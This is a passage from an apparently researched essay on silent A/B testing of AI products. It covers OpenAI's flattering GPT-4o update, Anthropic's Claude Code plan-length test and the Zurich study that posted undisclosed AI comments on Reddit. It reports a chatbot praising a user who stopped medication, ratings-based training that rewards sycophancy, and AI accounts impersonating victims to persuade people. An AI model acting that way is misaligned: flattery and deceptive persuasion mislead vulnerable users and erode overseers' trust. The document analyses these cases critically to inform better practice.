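| Slowing some users' web searches by a fraction of a second | 14% |
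| Testing ways to promote a security feature on a social network | 20% |
| Giving people false match scores on a dating site | 47% |
| Facebook's emotion study | 52% |
| Secretly watching men at urinals | 69% |
| Making visitors' browsers request web pages that their country may censor | 72% |

The slow searches came from a real A/B test on Bing. Microsoft didn't tell users about the test or let them opt out, and the test made the service slightly worse for some of them. Yet only 14% of the workers would have kept someone they cared about out of it, and 45% would have wanted that person included. Hiding friends' posts and giving false scores bothered people far more. People judged the experiments largely by their effects on users, which supports Mislavsky's team.

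The potential jurors put the experiments in a similar order, and 56% of them said no to the Facebook study. But someone might want to keep a depressed brother out of the Facebook study and still think Facebook should be allowed to run it, so Schechter and Bravo-Lillo asked separately whether the researchers should be allowed to proceed.

News coverage may also have affected the answers. Of the 76 workers who had not heard of the Facebook study, 45% said no, compared with 17 of the other 23 (74%), who had heard of it. The coverage may have turned people against the study, or those who disliked it may have been more likely to remember it. Twenty-three people are too few to show how large the difference is.

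### Freelancers and a Reddit forum

People in surveys judge an experiment from a short description, without having been subjected to it. In *The Experimental Hand* (2023), Rahman, Weiss and Karunakaran found that freelancers who got work through an online platform that repeatedly experimented on them came to see themselves as laboratory rats.

The freelancers had more at stake than someone who gets slower search results. If a platform changes how it ranks freelancers, some may lose work without knowing why, and they can't easily switch platforms without losing the reputation they have built up. Their situation is closer to that of people who use an AI assistant for work, and some Claude Code users have complained about tests in similar terms. People who depend on a product may mind never knowing when it will change again, even if any single test seems harmless.

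In April 2025, members of the Reddit forum r/changemyview learned that researchers from the University of Zurich had been experimenting on them for about four months. People on this forum post an opinion and invite others to change their mind. To test how persuasive AI could be in a real debate, the researchers posted more than 1,700 AI-written comments from accounts that looked like ordinary members, although the forum's rules banned undisclosed AI comments.

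The researchers randomly varied how the AI wrote its arguments. In one condition it saw only the post it was answering. In another it also received a second model's guess at the poster's age, gender, ethnicity, location and politics, based on their earlier posts. In a third it imitated comments that had won deltas before. According to the researchers' draft, the AI's comments won deltas three to six times as often as people's comments did. The personal details hardly helped, as comments written with them won deltas about 18% of the time, compared with 17% without them.

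The forum's moderators announced the experiment after the researchers told them about it. They were especially angry that the AI had posed as a rape victim, a counsellor for abuse victims, and a Black man opposed to Black Lives Matter. The researchers replied that they had checked every comment before posting it, and that the study would not have worked if people had known about it.

Unlike most A/B tests, this experiment went through an ethics review. The university said its committee had called the study exceptionally challenging and advised the researchers to inform participants as far as possible and follow the platform's rules. But the advice was not binding. The moderators also complained that the researchers had started tailoring arguments to individuals without going back to the committee.

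The university gave the lead researcher a formal warning but at first saw no reason to block publication, because it considered the risks minimal. After Reddit banned the accounts and threatened legal action, the researchers decided not to publish. The university said its committee would review such studies more strictly and consult online communities beforehand.

Both teams could cite this case as support. Members objected to lies about rape and to the use of a machine to guess at their private lives, which they would have hated even without an experiment. But they also objected that nobody had asked them. Straub and colleagues found that many social media users seem to know that academics experiment with fake accounts, but people who know this can still be upset to learn that they have been arguing with a fake account themselves.

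### Approval in place of consent

What people say in surveys about experiments may not match what they would choose. Chlond, Goeschl and Lohse (2025), in *Revealed preferences for policy experiments*, used a German programme that helps low-income households replace old refrigerators. When they asked people for the morally best way to encourage households to take part, 39% chose an experiment comparing two methods, and the rest chose one of the methods for everyone. When 500 other people voted on what would really happen to 200 households, with one randomly drawn vote deciding the outcome, 72% chose the experiment.

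Surveys about right and wrong may therefore exaggerate how strongly people oppose experiments in practice. Some of the gap may come from the questions, since people can think an experiment is acceptable without thinking it is the best option. The voters also stood to gain from the experiment, because some could later earn money by predicting its results. But Chlond and colleagues found that making this opportunity much more likely had little effect on the vote.

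But the voters were deciding for other people, so their votes don't show that the 200 households were willing to take part. A survey of chatbot users has a similar limit. If 76% of them had no objection to a test, a company with a million users would still be testing on about 240,000 people who did object, and it wouldn't know who they were. Van de Poel saw the same problem with letting a representative group consent for everyone.

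Surveys can still help a company decide what to test. Schechter and Bravo-Lillo hoped that researchers would use surveys to spot ethical problems before running an experiment. A review board might reasonably let a company test button colours without telling users, after a survey found that hardly anyone minded, and refuse a test that gave people false information. If a third of users objected to a test, the company would have good reason to ask each user for permission or to choose a different test.

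Giving people a choice may also reduce their objections. Vogt and colleagues mention research in which people said how likely they would be to choose treatment at a hospital running an experiment, and showed no aversion. A survey of other users would not give Maria this choice.

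## What two tests did to AI users

Defenders of silent testing mostly have low-risk changes in mind. Meyer, for example, accepts tests without consent only if they add no more than minimal risk. But a company has to judge the risk before it has the results, and it can badly misjudge it. In April 2025, OpenAI released a new version of its GPT-4o model partly because users in an A/B test had liked it, but the new version flattered people in dangerous ways. In March 2026, a Claude Code customer discovered that Anthropic had been shortening the plans he used to check the tool's work.

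### How OpenAI chose HH

GPT-4o was ChatGPT's default model. For the April update, OpenAI's engineers built many candidate versions and kept the handful that scored highest on tests of intelligence and safety. Hill and Valentino-DeVries (2025) report in *What OpenAI Did when ChatGPT users lost touch with reality*, a New York Times investigation, that OpenAI then compared the finalists in an A/B test, and a version that staff called HH clearly won. Four employees told the reporters that users preferred HH's answers and were more likely to come back to it every day.

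By then, the rate at which people returned had become an important measure at OpenAI. Nick Turley, who ran ChatGPT, recalled that when the company began tracking usage in early 2023, some colleagues objected because they didn't see why it mattered whether people used the product.

None of the safety checks before launch measured whether the model agreed with people too readily. According to OpenAI, the checks that could block a release dealt mostly with malicious users, though staff also tested the model's answers on topics such as suicide and health.

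The Model Behavior team, which was responsible for ChatGPT's tone, also tried HH and said it felt off. One member told the Times that HH was too eager to keep conversations going and to praise the user. Three employees said the team had set up a Slack channel to discuss sycophancy. OpenAI, however, said that nobody explicitly flagged sycophancy during hands-on testing and that some testers were more worried about tone and style. Both accounts could be true if the Slack discussion never became part of the formal review, but in that case OpenAI had a more specific warning than it described.

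OpenAI released HH anyway. The rollout began on Thursday 24 April and reached everyone the next day. Users soon complained that ChatGPT was calling them geniuses. By Sunday, the company had decided to withdraw HH, and late that night it changed the system prompt to reduce the flattery. The full rollback began on Monday 28 April and took about a day. HH had been the default for only a few days, but OpenAI's *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o* put ChatGPT's audience at 500 million people a week.

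### Why the test rewarded flattery

Like Cursor, OpenAI trains its models to give answers that score highly. The score combines several signals, and for this update OpenAI added one based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. These ratings are useful because a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but people also tend to like answers that agree with them. OpenAI concluded that its changes had together weakened the main signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

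Suppose a woman asks what the model thinks of her weak business plan. An honest answer scores 0.8 on the main signal and has a 50% chance of a thumbs-up. A flattering answer scores only 0.6 on the main signal but has an 80% chance of a thumbs-up. If the ratings count for a share w of the total, the scores are:

honest: 0.8(1 − w) + 0.5w = 0.8 − 0.3w

flattering: 0.6(1 − w) + 0.8w = 0.6 + 0.2w

The honest answer scores higher as long as w is below 0.4. Above that, training pushes the model towards flattery, even though nobody at the company wanted that. These numbers are invented, and OpenAI has not published its real weights. The update also changed how the model used its memory of earlier conversations and gave it fresher data. Each change had looked good on its own, so testing them separately would not have revealed a problem caused by combining them.

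The A/B test could not detect the flattery because it relied on much the same evidence as the training. A model that had learned to win thumbs-up ratings would do well in a test that counted them. OpenAI later admitted that the test lacked the right signals for sycophancy. Such signals had existed since at least 2022, when Anthropic built an evaluation for it.

The return visits were no more reassuring. In a month-long trial of chatbot voices that OpenAI and MIT ran with 981 people, those who used ChatGPT the most had the worst mental and social outcomes on average. MIT Media Lab's *OpenAI MIT research collaboration affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT* stresses that this was a correlation. Lonely people may use chatbots more, but the result should have made OpenAI hesitate to treat more frequent use as a sign that a version was good for people. The findings came out in March,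 a month before HH. Hill and Valentino-DeVries report that safety researchers had thought of suggesting breaks during very long sessions, but some colleagues considered the study too small and poorly designed, and the company did nothing with the idea for months.

Several things may explain why the public mocked a version that test users had preferred. The people who complained may not have been typical, since the Times describes them as OpenAI's most vocal users. They could also see what the chatbot was telling everyone else, and praise for your own idea means less once you learn that ChatGPT also praised a "soggy cereal cafe". The reason may also be partly technical. Georgetown Law's *Tech Brief* (2025) quotes Aidan McLaughlin, a model designer at OpenAI, who wrote that the update had launched with a system message that had unintended effects. If the A/B test used a different message, OpenAI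 released something slightly different from what it had tested.

Meyer argues that a company with no test has only somebody's hunch to go on. In this case the hunch of experienced staff was better than the test. Without the A/B results, their unease would have counted for more, and OpenAI might have delayed the launch. The software developer Simon Willison, commenting on OpenAI's account, thought the biggest mistake was letting automated checks and A/B tests overrule the human testers. A test that measures the wrong thing can give a company the confidence to ignore people who have noticed a real problem. This doesn't show that companies should trust hunches in general, since most of their ideas fail when tested.

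### Which version did the harm

Most reports of ChatGPT users who became delusional or took their own lives are about versions of GPT-4o other than the April update, or don't identify the version. Many people nevertheless associate these reports with the April update.

The evidence about HH itself is mostly what it wrote. Georgetown Law's brief cites a user who said they had stopped taking medication and were hearing radio signals through the walls. ChatGPT replied, "I'm proud of you for speaking your truth so clearly and powerfully." After an hour's conversation, it told another user that they were a messenger from God. *The User Is Always… a Genius!* describes a user who pretended to have an eating disorder and got ChatGPT to write affirmations celebrating hunger.

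Some of these users were deliberately provoking the chatbot, so their screenshots show how HH behaved but don't show that it hurt anyone. With an audience that large, though, someone probably sent similar messages in earnest. OpenAI acknowledged that the update had validated doubts, fuelled anger and urged impulsive actions.

In March, before HH, OpenAI's leaders were already receiving many emails from people who said that ChatGPT understood them as no person ever had and was revealing mysteries of the universe. When OpenAI withdrew HH, it went back to GG, a version from late March. Sam Altman, the chief executive, had said that "the last couple of" updates had made the chatbot too sycophantic, and according to the Times these included GG. But OpenAI didn't want to lose GG's improvements in maths, science and coding. The rollback removed the worst flattery but returned hundreds of millions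 of people to a version the company knew was also flawed.

Adam Raine, a 16-year-old from California, died in this earlier period, on 11 April. He had begun talking to ChatGPT about suicide in March, and his parents later sued OpenAI. Edelson's *The attorney who's been ahead of big tech for decades*, on the website of the parents' law firm, notes that he died less than three weeks before OpenAI explained the rollback, but his death also came about two weeks before OpenAI released HH to the public.

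Nobody has publicly established which version was involved in most of the other cases. The Times found nearly 50 people who had mental health crises during conversations with ChatGPT in 2025. Nine of them went to hospital and three died. The reporters do not link any of the deaths to HH and describe crises that continued through spring and summer, long after OpenAI had withdrawn it.

Later lawsuits blame GPT-4o's design in general. Tech Justice Law's *Kristie Alice Carrier v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) alleges that OpenAI built the model to be sycophantic to keep users hooked, and that this led to Alice Carrier's death. Tech Justice Law's *Michael Lines v. OpenAI Complaint* (2026) concerns a man who attempted suicide after talking to the model. Eight US states also sued in October 2026. They cite the sycophancy of some models as evidence that OpenAI manipulated users and encouraged dependency,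 according to Bernard and Hendrix's *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI* (2026). The courts have yet to decide these accusations, none of which depends on the four days when HH was the default.

These cases also don't show how often ChatGPT caused a crisis, because some of the people might have become ill without it. An A/B test could have helped to distinguish the crises ChatGPT caused from those that would have happened anyway, if OpenAI had counted signs of crisis among the users of each version. But in the spring of 2025 the company was searching conversations for fraud and foreign influence campaigns, not for distress.

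OpenAI later began to look for signs of psychosis and mania in users' conversations. After releasing GPT-5 in August, it estimated from a sample that 0.07% of users showed possible signs, or about 560,000 people out of 800 million. They may have been ill before they used ChatGPT, and the estimate is for a later, safer model. Still, at that rate, an A/B test of 100,000 users would include about 70 people with such signs. A company that tests a new chatbot personality on its ordinary users is almost certainly testing it on some people in a fragile state, even if it doesn't know who they are.

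### The 40-line plan

The second test involved Claude Code's plan mode, in which Claude first writes a plan. Anthropic's *Plan mode* explains that Claude cannot edit files until the user accepts the plan, so people review the design while changing it still only requires editing a document. The programmer Armin Ronacher (2025) examined the feature and found that it was largely an extra prompt, which the software inserts when the user turns plan mode on. Changing a few sentences of that prompt can therefore change every plan a user sees.

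Anthropic's test changed a few sentences in Claude's instructions for writing plans. *Plan Mode*, a chapter in an online guide based on recovered source code, describes four versions. The standard instructions told Claude to begin with a section on context and keep the plan short enough to scan. The second version allowed one line of context. The third told Claude to leave out the background and said that most good plans were under 40 lines. The fourth set a hard limit of 40 lines and told Claude to delete prose, not file paths, if the plan ran over.

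Anthropic had some reason to test plan length. According to a comment in the code, users had rejected about 20% of plans under 2,000 characters and 50% of those over 20,000. But difficult jobs need longer plans and give the user more to object to, so these figures don't show that long plans are worse. To find out whether length itself mattered, Anthropic had to ask for shorter plans on the same kinds of jobs and compare the results.

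The customer who discovered the test was building a tool for displaying plans, and his own plans had turned into terse bullet points. He inspected the Claude Code program on his computer and found the name of an experiment and its four versions. AI Productivity's *Anthropic Is Silently A/B Testing Claude Code's Plan Mode on Paying Users* reports that the software recorded each plan's length, whether the user approved it, and which version the user had. Users got no notice that they were in a test and had no way to leave it.

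He published his complaint, *Anthropic, do not A/B test my workflow*, on 13 March 2026, and the engineer who had run the test replied in the public discussion. According to the complaint, the engineer had expected shorter plans to help people hit their rate limits (caps on how much a subscriber can use the tool in a given period) less often, without making the finished work much worse. The test covered thousands of users, and the man who complained had been in the group with the 40-line limit. The engineer said he had ended the experiment because early results were not "showing much impact on rate limits".

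The source code lists the average cost of a session as the main measure. This fits the engineer's explanation, since a cheaper session uses less of a subscriber's allowance, but it also saves Anthropic money. Users might have accepted the test as a way to make their allowance last longer and still wanted to know that it saved Anthropic money.

### Whether users should be able to opt out

In the engineer's defense, the test had a plausible benefit for customers, affected a small share of them, and ended when the benefit didn't appear. He also gave a direct public explanation, which most people in A/B tests never get. Even AI Productivity, which was harshly critical, accepted that such testing is standard practice for consumer products and that some programmers prefer short plans.

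The critics thought Claude Code should not count as an ordinary consumer product. Some subscribers pay $200 a month for it and use it for their jobs. If its work gets worse, they need to know whether the cause is the model, a deliberate product change or an experiment. The man who complained had no way to tell. Two programmers on the same team could get plans of very different quality from Claude Code and argue over whether it had deteriorated. The man wanted Anthropic to be open about its tests and let users configure the tool and opt out of tests.

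AI Productivity's main concern was that people use the plan to oversee the AI. This makes the test harder to defend than a test of how a greeting is worded. Suppose Claude misunderstands a request and plans to delete an old login system that another program still uses. A full plan might explain that Claude thinks nothing depends on the old system, and the programmer would spot the mistake. A 40-line plan might only list the files to remove. If she approved it sooner because she had less to check, the company's records would still count a quick approval. Approvals and thumbs-up ratings can both rise when an answer gives people fewer reasons to object.

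There is no good evidence that the shorter plans caused such mistakes. The customer said his work had suffered but gave no measurements, and Claude Code had other quality problems that spring. Anthropic has not published its full results. The main uncertainty is whether the test did any harm beyond annoying people and wasting their time.

Anthropic would have learned somewhat less if users could opt out. The people who leave a test of short plans are probably the ones who read plans most carefully, so the results from everyone else would make short plans look safer than they are. But asking people first would have done little to distort the main result, since knowing about a test hardly changes what a 40-line plan costs to produce. Anthropic could have invited volunteers, told them the plans would be shorter, and measured how often they hit their limits. Volunteers could have asked for more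 detail whenever they wanted it, which would have raised costs a little but shown Anthropic when 40 lines were too few.

AI Productivity suggested making plan length a setting, which would have satisfied people on both sides of the argument about length. Anthropic would still have had to choose a default, because many people never change their settings. The setting would also have helped only with this test. Someone who objects to any unexplained change in a tool she uses for work needs a way to opt out of all experiments, and she can't look for one unless she knows that experiments happen.

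### Comparing the two

A bad plan can waste a day or put a fault into a program, while a chatbot that praises someone for giving up medication can endanger a life. Yet both changes looked minor to the people who made them. OpenAI did not announce HH in advance because it expected a fairly subtle update, and the planning test only changed instructions about length and format. If staff had sorted tests by how large the change seemed, they might have given both the same light review. Asking what people relied on the product for would have been more useful. OpenAI later wrote that it had not paid enough attention to how many people used ChatGPT for deeply personal advice.

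Both companies could quickly reverse their software changes. The engineer ended his experiment, and OpenAI's rollback took about a day. The effects on users can be harder to reverse. A programmer can usually restore earlier code once she notices the fault, but if someone quarrelled with his family on the chatbot's advice, rolling back the software doesn't undo the quarrel.

The planning test became known only because one customer had the unusual skills needed to inspect Claude Code, which runs on the user's own computer and contained traces of the test. ChatGPT's instructions stay on OpenAI's servers, so a user in the HH test could not have found them in the same way. Staff noticed the flattery before launch, and the public noticed it within days of launch, when everyone had the same version and could compare replies online. While HH was still only a test, a user who got it had no reason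 to think that other users were getting less flattering replies.

Asking for consent would have addressed much of the Claude Code customer's complaint. He would have known why his plans were getting shorter, and he could have refused. Consent would have helped less with HH. OpenAI could have told people that it was testing a new personality, but it had not identified the danger clearly enough to warn them about it. People who had agreed to the test might have reported that HH praised them too much, which a thumbs-up can't convey. But only a small number of users were in that test, and a consent form for it would not have reached the hundreds of millions who got HH at launch. Testing for sycophancy, or paying more attention to the staff who said that HH felt off, might have protected them.

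Telling people afterwards could still have helped. In July 2025, Georgetown Law's brief listed as an open question how OpenAI had told users that some of the replies they received had raised safety concerns. OpenAI had explained the rollback on its blog, which many ChatGPT users never read. Someone who had asked about stopping a medicine on 26 April might have changed her mind if a message in the app had told her that the chatbot had been agreeing with nearly everyone that weekend.

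## What AI companies tell users

AI companies mostly tell users about testing in privacy policies, terms of service and release notes. The wording is usually too broad for users to tell whether they have been in a test.

### Policies and settings

OpenAI's *US privacy policy* (2026) lists the company's purposes for using people's data, including to "improve and develop our Services and conduct research". Unlike Facebook's policy in January 2012, it includes the word "research", but it gives readers no more information about any particular test.

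A privacy policy covers only what the company records, so users have to look in the terms of service to find out what it may change. Anthropic's *Consumer Terms of Service* (2025) let the company modify its services "at any time without notice to you" and use people's conversations to improve the product. A careful reader could conclude from these clauses that Anthropic may change her assistant and study how she reacts, but she would not learn from either clause that other customers may be getting something different.

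Anthropic promises subscribers at least 30 days' notice of a price increase, but a change that makes the tool worse could come without notice.

When Anthropic writes to customers about research, it usually means research they volunteer for. Anthropic's *Updates to our Privacy Policy* says that since July 2026 the policy has described the data it collects from people who "choose to take part" in studies, surveys or interviews. Anthropic also has a supplementary privacy policy for them. The people in Anthropic's test of shorter plans had no choice about taking part, but someone who read this might think that all of its research on customers is voluntary.

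The table compares what users of ChatGPT and Claude Code can find out.

| | ChatGPT | Claude Code |
|---|---|---|
| Does the company admit to testing on users? | Yes, in a 2025 blog post and some release notes | Staff have confirmed individual tests after users noticed them |
| Can users see which version they have? | They can see the model's name, but not their test group | The same, though one customer found his group by inspecting the program |
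| Can they opt out? | They can opt out of model training, but the privacy policy lists no control for tests | They can turn off usage metrics and surveys, and possibly some tests |
| Do they learn the results? | Occasionally, in general terms | Rarely, and usually after complaints |

The "possibly" refers to a setting that few people would find. Anthropic's *Data usage* explains how to turn off usage metrics, error reports and surveys in Claude Code, but does not mention experiments. Anthropic's *Environment variables* describes a setting that stops the program from fetching feature flags, which are remote switches that let a company turn something on for some users and leave it off for others. Users would have to know what a feature flag is, and they would lose some features by using the setting. It would probably keep them out of some tests, but might not keep them out of a test that runs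 entirely on Anthropic's servers.

Knowing the model's name doesn't help much either. OpenAI has said that ChatGPT will tell users which model is active if they ask, but it made five major updates to GPT-4o's personality and helpfulness in the model's first year without changing the name. In June 2026, some subscribers who had selected GPT-5.5 Pro suspected that OpenAI was secretly giving them its successor. Digital Today reported that tasks which used to take about ten minutes were taking some of them more than an hour, but the subscribers had no way to check which model they were using. OpenAI released GPT-5.6 three weeks later, so the suspicion is plausible, but a fault or heavy traffic could also have slowed the model down.

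### What "experimental" means

Google opened Bard, its first public chatbot, in March 2023 and called it an experiment. In *This Is An Experimental Blog Post*, published the following month, Irina Raicu, who runs an internet ethics programme at Santa Clara University, quotes a Bloomberg report on Google employees who thought the chatbot was not ready. According to the report, some employees said Google's leaders had decided that if they called new products experiments, "the public might forgive their shortcomings".

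This account comes from unhappy staff, so it doesn't prove what their managers were thinking, and the label could have been an honest warning. But Raicu noticed other companies using the word "experimental" in the same way, and suspected they hoped it would protect them from blame. As an illustration, she imagined a company releasing "experimental" woolly mammoths into city neighbourhoods and looking forward to the public's feedback.

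The label has legal force for some customers. Anthropic's *Service Specific Terms*, which apply to businesses, state that a product in "beta, preview or similar trial form" may not be suitable for serious use, and limit Anthropic's liability for it to $1,000 or the customer's fees for the past year, whichever is less. A firm that had paid $50,000 and lost important files to a preview tool could claim at most $1,000. Ordinary subscribers get everything "as is", labeled or not, so for them "preview" is mainly a warning.

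A "beta" label doesn't show whether someone has volunteered to test a feature. In late September 2026, OpenAI gave large organizations a beta of an agent that works in the background, but left it off by default, so they had to agree before it was turned on. In October, it released a beta feature that suggests a programmer's next message, and turned it on by default for people on its Pro plans. A beta can also involve people who have never seen the label. In November, Anthropic began rolling out a beta that lets Claude join a video call as a visible participant and take notes. One person on the call chooses to bring it, and the others may not know that it is unfinished.

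People can't learn from these words whether the company is comparing versions or how it decides who gets each one. A user could correctly understand "research preview" to mean that the product is unfinished and the company wants comments, and still not know that she might be in a randomized experiment.

### OpenAI's promises since May 2025

OpenAI used to be vague about changes to its models. When it updated GPT-4o in August 2024, it told users that experiments showed people tended to prefer the new version. According to Digital Trends, OpenAI said it would have liked to describe exactly how the answers differed, but that measuring and communicating such differences was still "an ongoing area of research".

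After withdrawing the flattering update in 2025, OpenAI admitted that its release notes had contained too little information about the changes. It promised to communicate about updates to ChatGPT's models "whether 'subtle' or not", and to explain their known limitations. Near the end of the same post, it promised only to "try" to communicate subtle changes that could meaningfully affect how people interact with ChatGPT. It planned to use the opt-in alpha phase only "in some cases".

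OpenAI's disclosure has clearly improved since 2024, and its *Model Release Notes* now include some very small changes. In January 2026, it told users that it was updating GPT-5.2's default personality through the system prompt, the same kind of change that Maria's company made without telling users. In March, it announced that another model would use fewer teasing phrases such as "You'll never believe…".

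OpenAI has also left some updates out of its notes. In June 2025, about a month after the promise, it announced that it was withdrawing a version of its o4-mini model because automated monitoring had detected more content flags. It had released that version less than a week earlier to improve the length of answers. The notes have an entry for the withdrawal but none for the release.

A longer delay followed in 2026. On 10 January, OpenAI reduced how long GPT-5.2 thought before answering at its Standard and Light settings, because it had observed that users preferred faster answers. By mistake, it also reduced the Extended setting, which people choose when they want the model to think longer. OpenAI restored Extended 25 days later, on 4 February, and the notes describe the January cut only in the entry for that date. In that entry, OpenAI says it adjusts thinking time based on "ongoing experiments",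 but doesn't say who is in them or what else it measures.

OpenAI has only partly kept its promise about known limitations. It listed some for a voice update in June 2025, including unexpected changes in pitch and occasional sounds resembling advertisements, but its short announcements about tone in early 2026 describe only improvements. Neither set of release notes mentions an alpha phase for a change in ChatGPT's personality. OpenAI may have invited volunteers privately, and its promise about alpha phases was loose enough to allow very few of them.

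Even if OpenAI fully kept its promise to announce updates, it would not have to announce most A/B tests, because a version that it tries on a few users and then drops never becomes an update. Maria could have read every release note without learning about such a test.

OpenAI can choose to announce a test in advance. In February 2026, it told the public that it was beginning to test advertisements in ChatGPT on logged-in adults in the United States who used the free or cheapest paid plan (OpenAI, 2026). Users could therefore tell whether they might see the ads. They would have noticed the ads anyway, so OpenAI had less to gain from keeping quiet than it does when it tests a change in ChatGPT's tone.

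### Claude Code in April 2026

Anthropic had to explain a test and a decline in quality in the same week. On 22 April, visitors to its pricing page found that Claude Code was no longer included in the $20-a-month Pro plan, only in plans costing $100 or $200. Anthropic had not announced the change. Its head of growth, Amol Avasare, then wrote on Twitter that this was a test on about 2% of new sign-ups and did not affect existing subscribers.

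In *Is Claude Code going to cost $100/month?*, Willison (2026) doubted this explanation because everyone he had talked to could see the new prices. Anthropic restored the page within hours. Avasare wrote that changing the public page and documentation for a test on so few people had been a mistake. He did not say that the test was over.

Most of the people who were upset were therefore not in the test. Willison, who teaches people to use Claude Code, spent an hour trying to find out what had happened, and wrote that he would not teach journalists a tool that cost $100 a month. People in the test were in some ways better off than those whose plans Anthropic had shortened in March. They could see the offer before paying and turn it down, though they couldn't know that other newcomers were offered more for the same $20. A price test is also one of the few tests that telling people first would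 clearly ruin, because hardly anyone would accept the worse offer if they could wait for the better one.

Subscribers had been complaining for weeks that Claude Code was getting worse. *Anthropic is facing a wave of user backlash* (Nolan, 2026) describes a widely shared analysis, apparently by a senior director at the chipmaker AMD, which found that Claude had begun to edit files before reading enough of them and described it as "unusable for complex engineering tasks". Some people suspected Anthropic of weakening the model to save computing power, which the company denied. Boris Cherny, who leads Claude Code, replied that Anthropic had reduced the default effort because users complained that the model used too much of their allowance, and that it had notified them in a pop-up. Many users still complained that Anthropic had not drawn their attention to the change.

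On 23 April, Anthropic's *An update on recent Claude Code quality reports* traced the complaints to three changes. The first was the lower default effort, which lasted from 4 March to 7 April. The second, made on 26 March, was meant to delete Claude's old reasoning once, when someone returned to a session after more than an hour. A bug caused the deletion to repeat at every later step, leaving Claude without a record of why it was doing things, until Anthropic fixed it on 10 April. The third was a line added to the system prompt on 16 April, limiting Claude to 25 words between actions and usually 100 in its final answer. Weeks of internal testing had found no problem, but a broader set of tests then showed a 3% drop on one measure, and Anthropic removed the line on 20 April.

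Anthropic did not describe any of these changes as an A/B test, but they could easily have looked like one to a customer because each affected different people at different times. Anthropic also reported that two unrelated experiments had made the forgetting bug hard to reproduce, and that one of them, a change in how Claude Code displayed its reasoning, had hidden the bug in most sessions. Customers have little chance of identifying the cause of a problem when the engineers who run the experiments can't easily do so.

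Anthropic gave a far more detailed explanation than customers usually get and reset every subscriber's usage limits, but the explanation came late. Nolan (2026) writes in *Anthropic says engineering missteps were behind Claude Code’s monthlong decline* that the company had at first implied that users were largely to blame. Dave Kennedy, who runs a security firm, said his team had measured a 47% fall in the quality of Claude's code. He was glad of the explanation but called the month's wait "crummy". Anthropic rejected the charge that it had not been transparent.

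Anthropic promised to test every change to Claude Code's system prompt more broadly, and opened an account on X to explain product decisions. It also promised to roll out changes more gradually when they might make Claude less capable. Gradual rollouts should protect most users from a bad change, but they will also create more periods when two colleagues have different versions, and Anthropic did not promise to tell users which version they have.

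### A test that people agreed to

OpenAI's trial of chatbot voices with MIT is an example of a more open experiment. The researchers got consent, excluded anyone who reported being under 18, and registered the study beforehand, which makes it harder to choose flattering measures once the results are in. They published their findings in OpenAI and MIT Media Lab's *Early methods for studying affective use and emotional wellbeing in ChatGPT*, so the 981 participants could learn, for instance, that the more engaging voice had not led to worse outcomes than the neutral voice or text.

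A month later, OpenAI gave the flattering GPT-4o update to what it called "a small number of our users". It has not said how many there were or how long the test lasted, and those users had no way to find out that they had been in it. Both experiments tested how people responded to a change in a chatbot's manner.

OpenAI couldn't run every test like the trial. Paying 981 people $100 each cost nearly $100,000 in payments alone, and the study took four weeks. A company could reasonably refuse to do that to compare two button colours. But the trial asked people about their loneliness, which usage records can't measure. $100,000 is not much to pay for that information when a company plans to change the personality of a chatbot that hundreds of millions of people use.

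In the second part of the same project, OpenAI's software analysed nearly 40 million ChatGPT interactions from ordinary use. This didn't change the answers anyone received, so it raises a question more about privacy than about experiments. Still, even in this unusually careful project, consent covered only a small part of the data.

### Asking for volunteers

A company could test new versions only on people who sign up for them, as OpenAI proposed with its alpha phase. Of the possible remedies, this comes closest to informed consent, and volunteers can also explain what they dislike. But it makes the results less reliable.

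Suppose a share s of users take part in a test, and the change affects participants and non-participants differently by d percentage points. If the company assumes that everyone would react as the participants did, its estimate for all users will be wrong by

(1 − s) × d

Suppose shorter answers raise the return rate by 2 points more among participants than among other people. If 5% of users volunteer, the test's estimate for all users is off by 0.95 × 2 = 1.9 points. If everyone is included by default and 5% leave, it is off by 0.05 × 2 = 0.1 points. People who leave may differ more from participants than people who don't volunteer do, but even a 10-point difference would put the estimate off by only 0.5 points.

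Relying on volunteers also makes the test smaller. If a company invites 200,000 users and 5% accept, it has 5,000 for each version. With a return rate of about 40%, the standard error of the difference between versions would be roughly 1 percentage point, and a real gain of 0.6 points would be indistinguishable from chance. If the company instead enrolls all 200,000 by default and 5% opt out, 95,000 remain for each version and the standard error is about 0.2 points.

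This makes tests on volunteers unreliable for measuring small improvements, but companies could reasonably use them to look for serious faults first. If a few thousand people had known they were trying a new chatbot personality and had somewhere to write comments, they might well have complained that it praised everything.

### A notice and a way out

An opt-out reduces accuracy much less, but it does little for people who don't know about it. Arena, the website where visitors compare models, has a standing notice that it runs experiments from time to time and that visitors may notice "differences in behavior compared to other users" (Arena, 2026). While one experiment was running, it also published *Certain models not accessible in Direct or Side-by-Side modes* (2026), which explained that some users might temporarily lose access to certain models and that the purpose was to refine its usage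 limits. Someone who noticed a missing model could find out why, but the notices are on a help site, where people mostly look after something has gone wrong.

A notice inside the product reaches more people, but many still miss it. Anthropic explained Claude Code's lower default effort in a pop-up, then added startup notices and a selector for changing it back. Most users kept the new default. Some may have preferred it, but the complaints suggest that many missed the message, even though they were programmers who cared a great deal about how the tool worked.

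Notices can also be too frequent. In *Give users an option to opt out of response selection*, a user describes deleting chats to avoid choosing between two answers, which gave OpenAI no useful information. *A/B Testing UX Is Actively Discouraging Feedback and Producing Garbage Data* suggests that ChatGPT should detect when someone is concentrating and avoid interrupting them. A setting that people could change once would annoy them less than a request in the middle of their work.

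Firefox, the web browser made by the non-profit Mozilla, has had such a setting for years. It lets Mozilla install and run "studies", which try out features on some users before a wider release. The setting is on by default, and anyone can turn it off. Firefox also has a page that lists the studies a user's browser is in or has been in, with a short description of each, and lets her leave one without leaving the others. A separate troubleshooting page shows which version she was assigned. The list doesn't usually include what Mozilla learned, but it would have answered most of the questions Maria had in March.

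Letting users opt out makes Mozilla's studies somewhat less accurate. People who turn off the browser's data collection are also removed from studies, so the results underrepresent those who care most about privacy. Leaving a default setting unchanged does not amount to consent, since many people never open their settings. What an opt-out covers also depends on what the company counts as a study. In December 2017, Mozilla used its study system to install a promotion for the television series *Mr. Robot*, although users who had left studies on to help improve the browser had not agreed to advertising. Users found an extension they didn't recognize, some feared it was malicious software, and Mozilla apologized.

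An AI company could copy the setting and the list without much difficulty. It already has to record which experimental group each account is in. After some Claude Code sessions, Anthropic already asks users for permission to look at the transcript, and they can choose yes, no or "Don't ask again".

### Telling people afterwards

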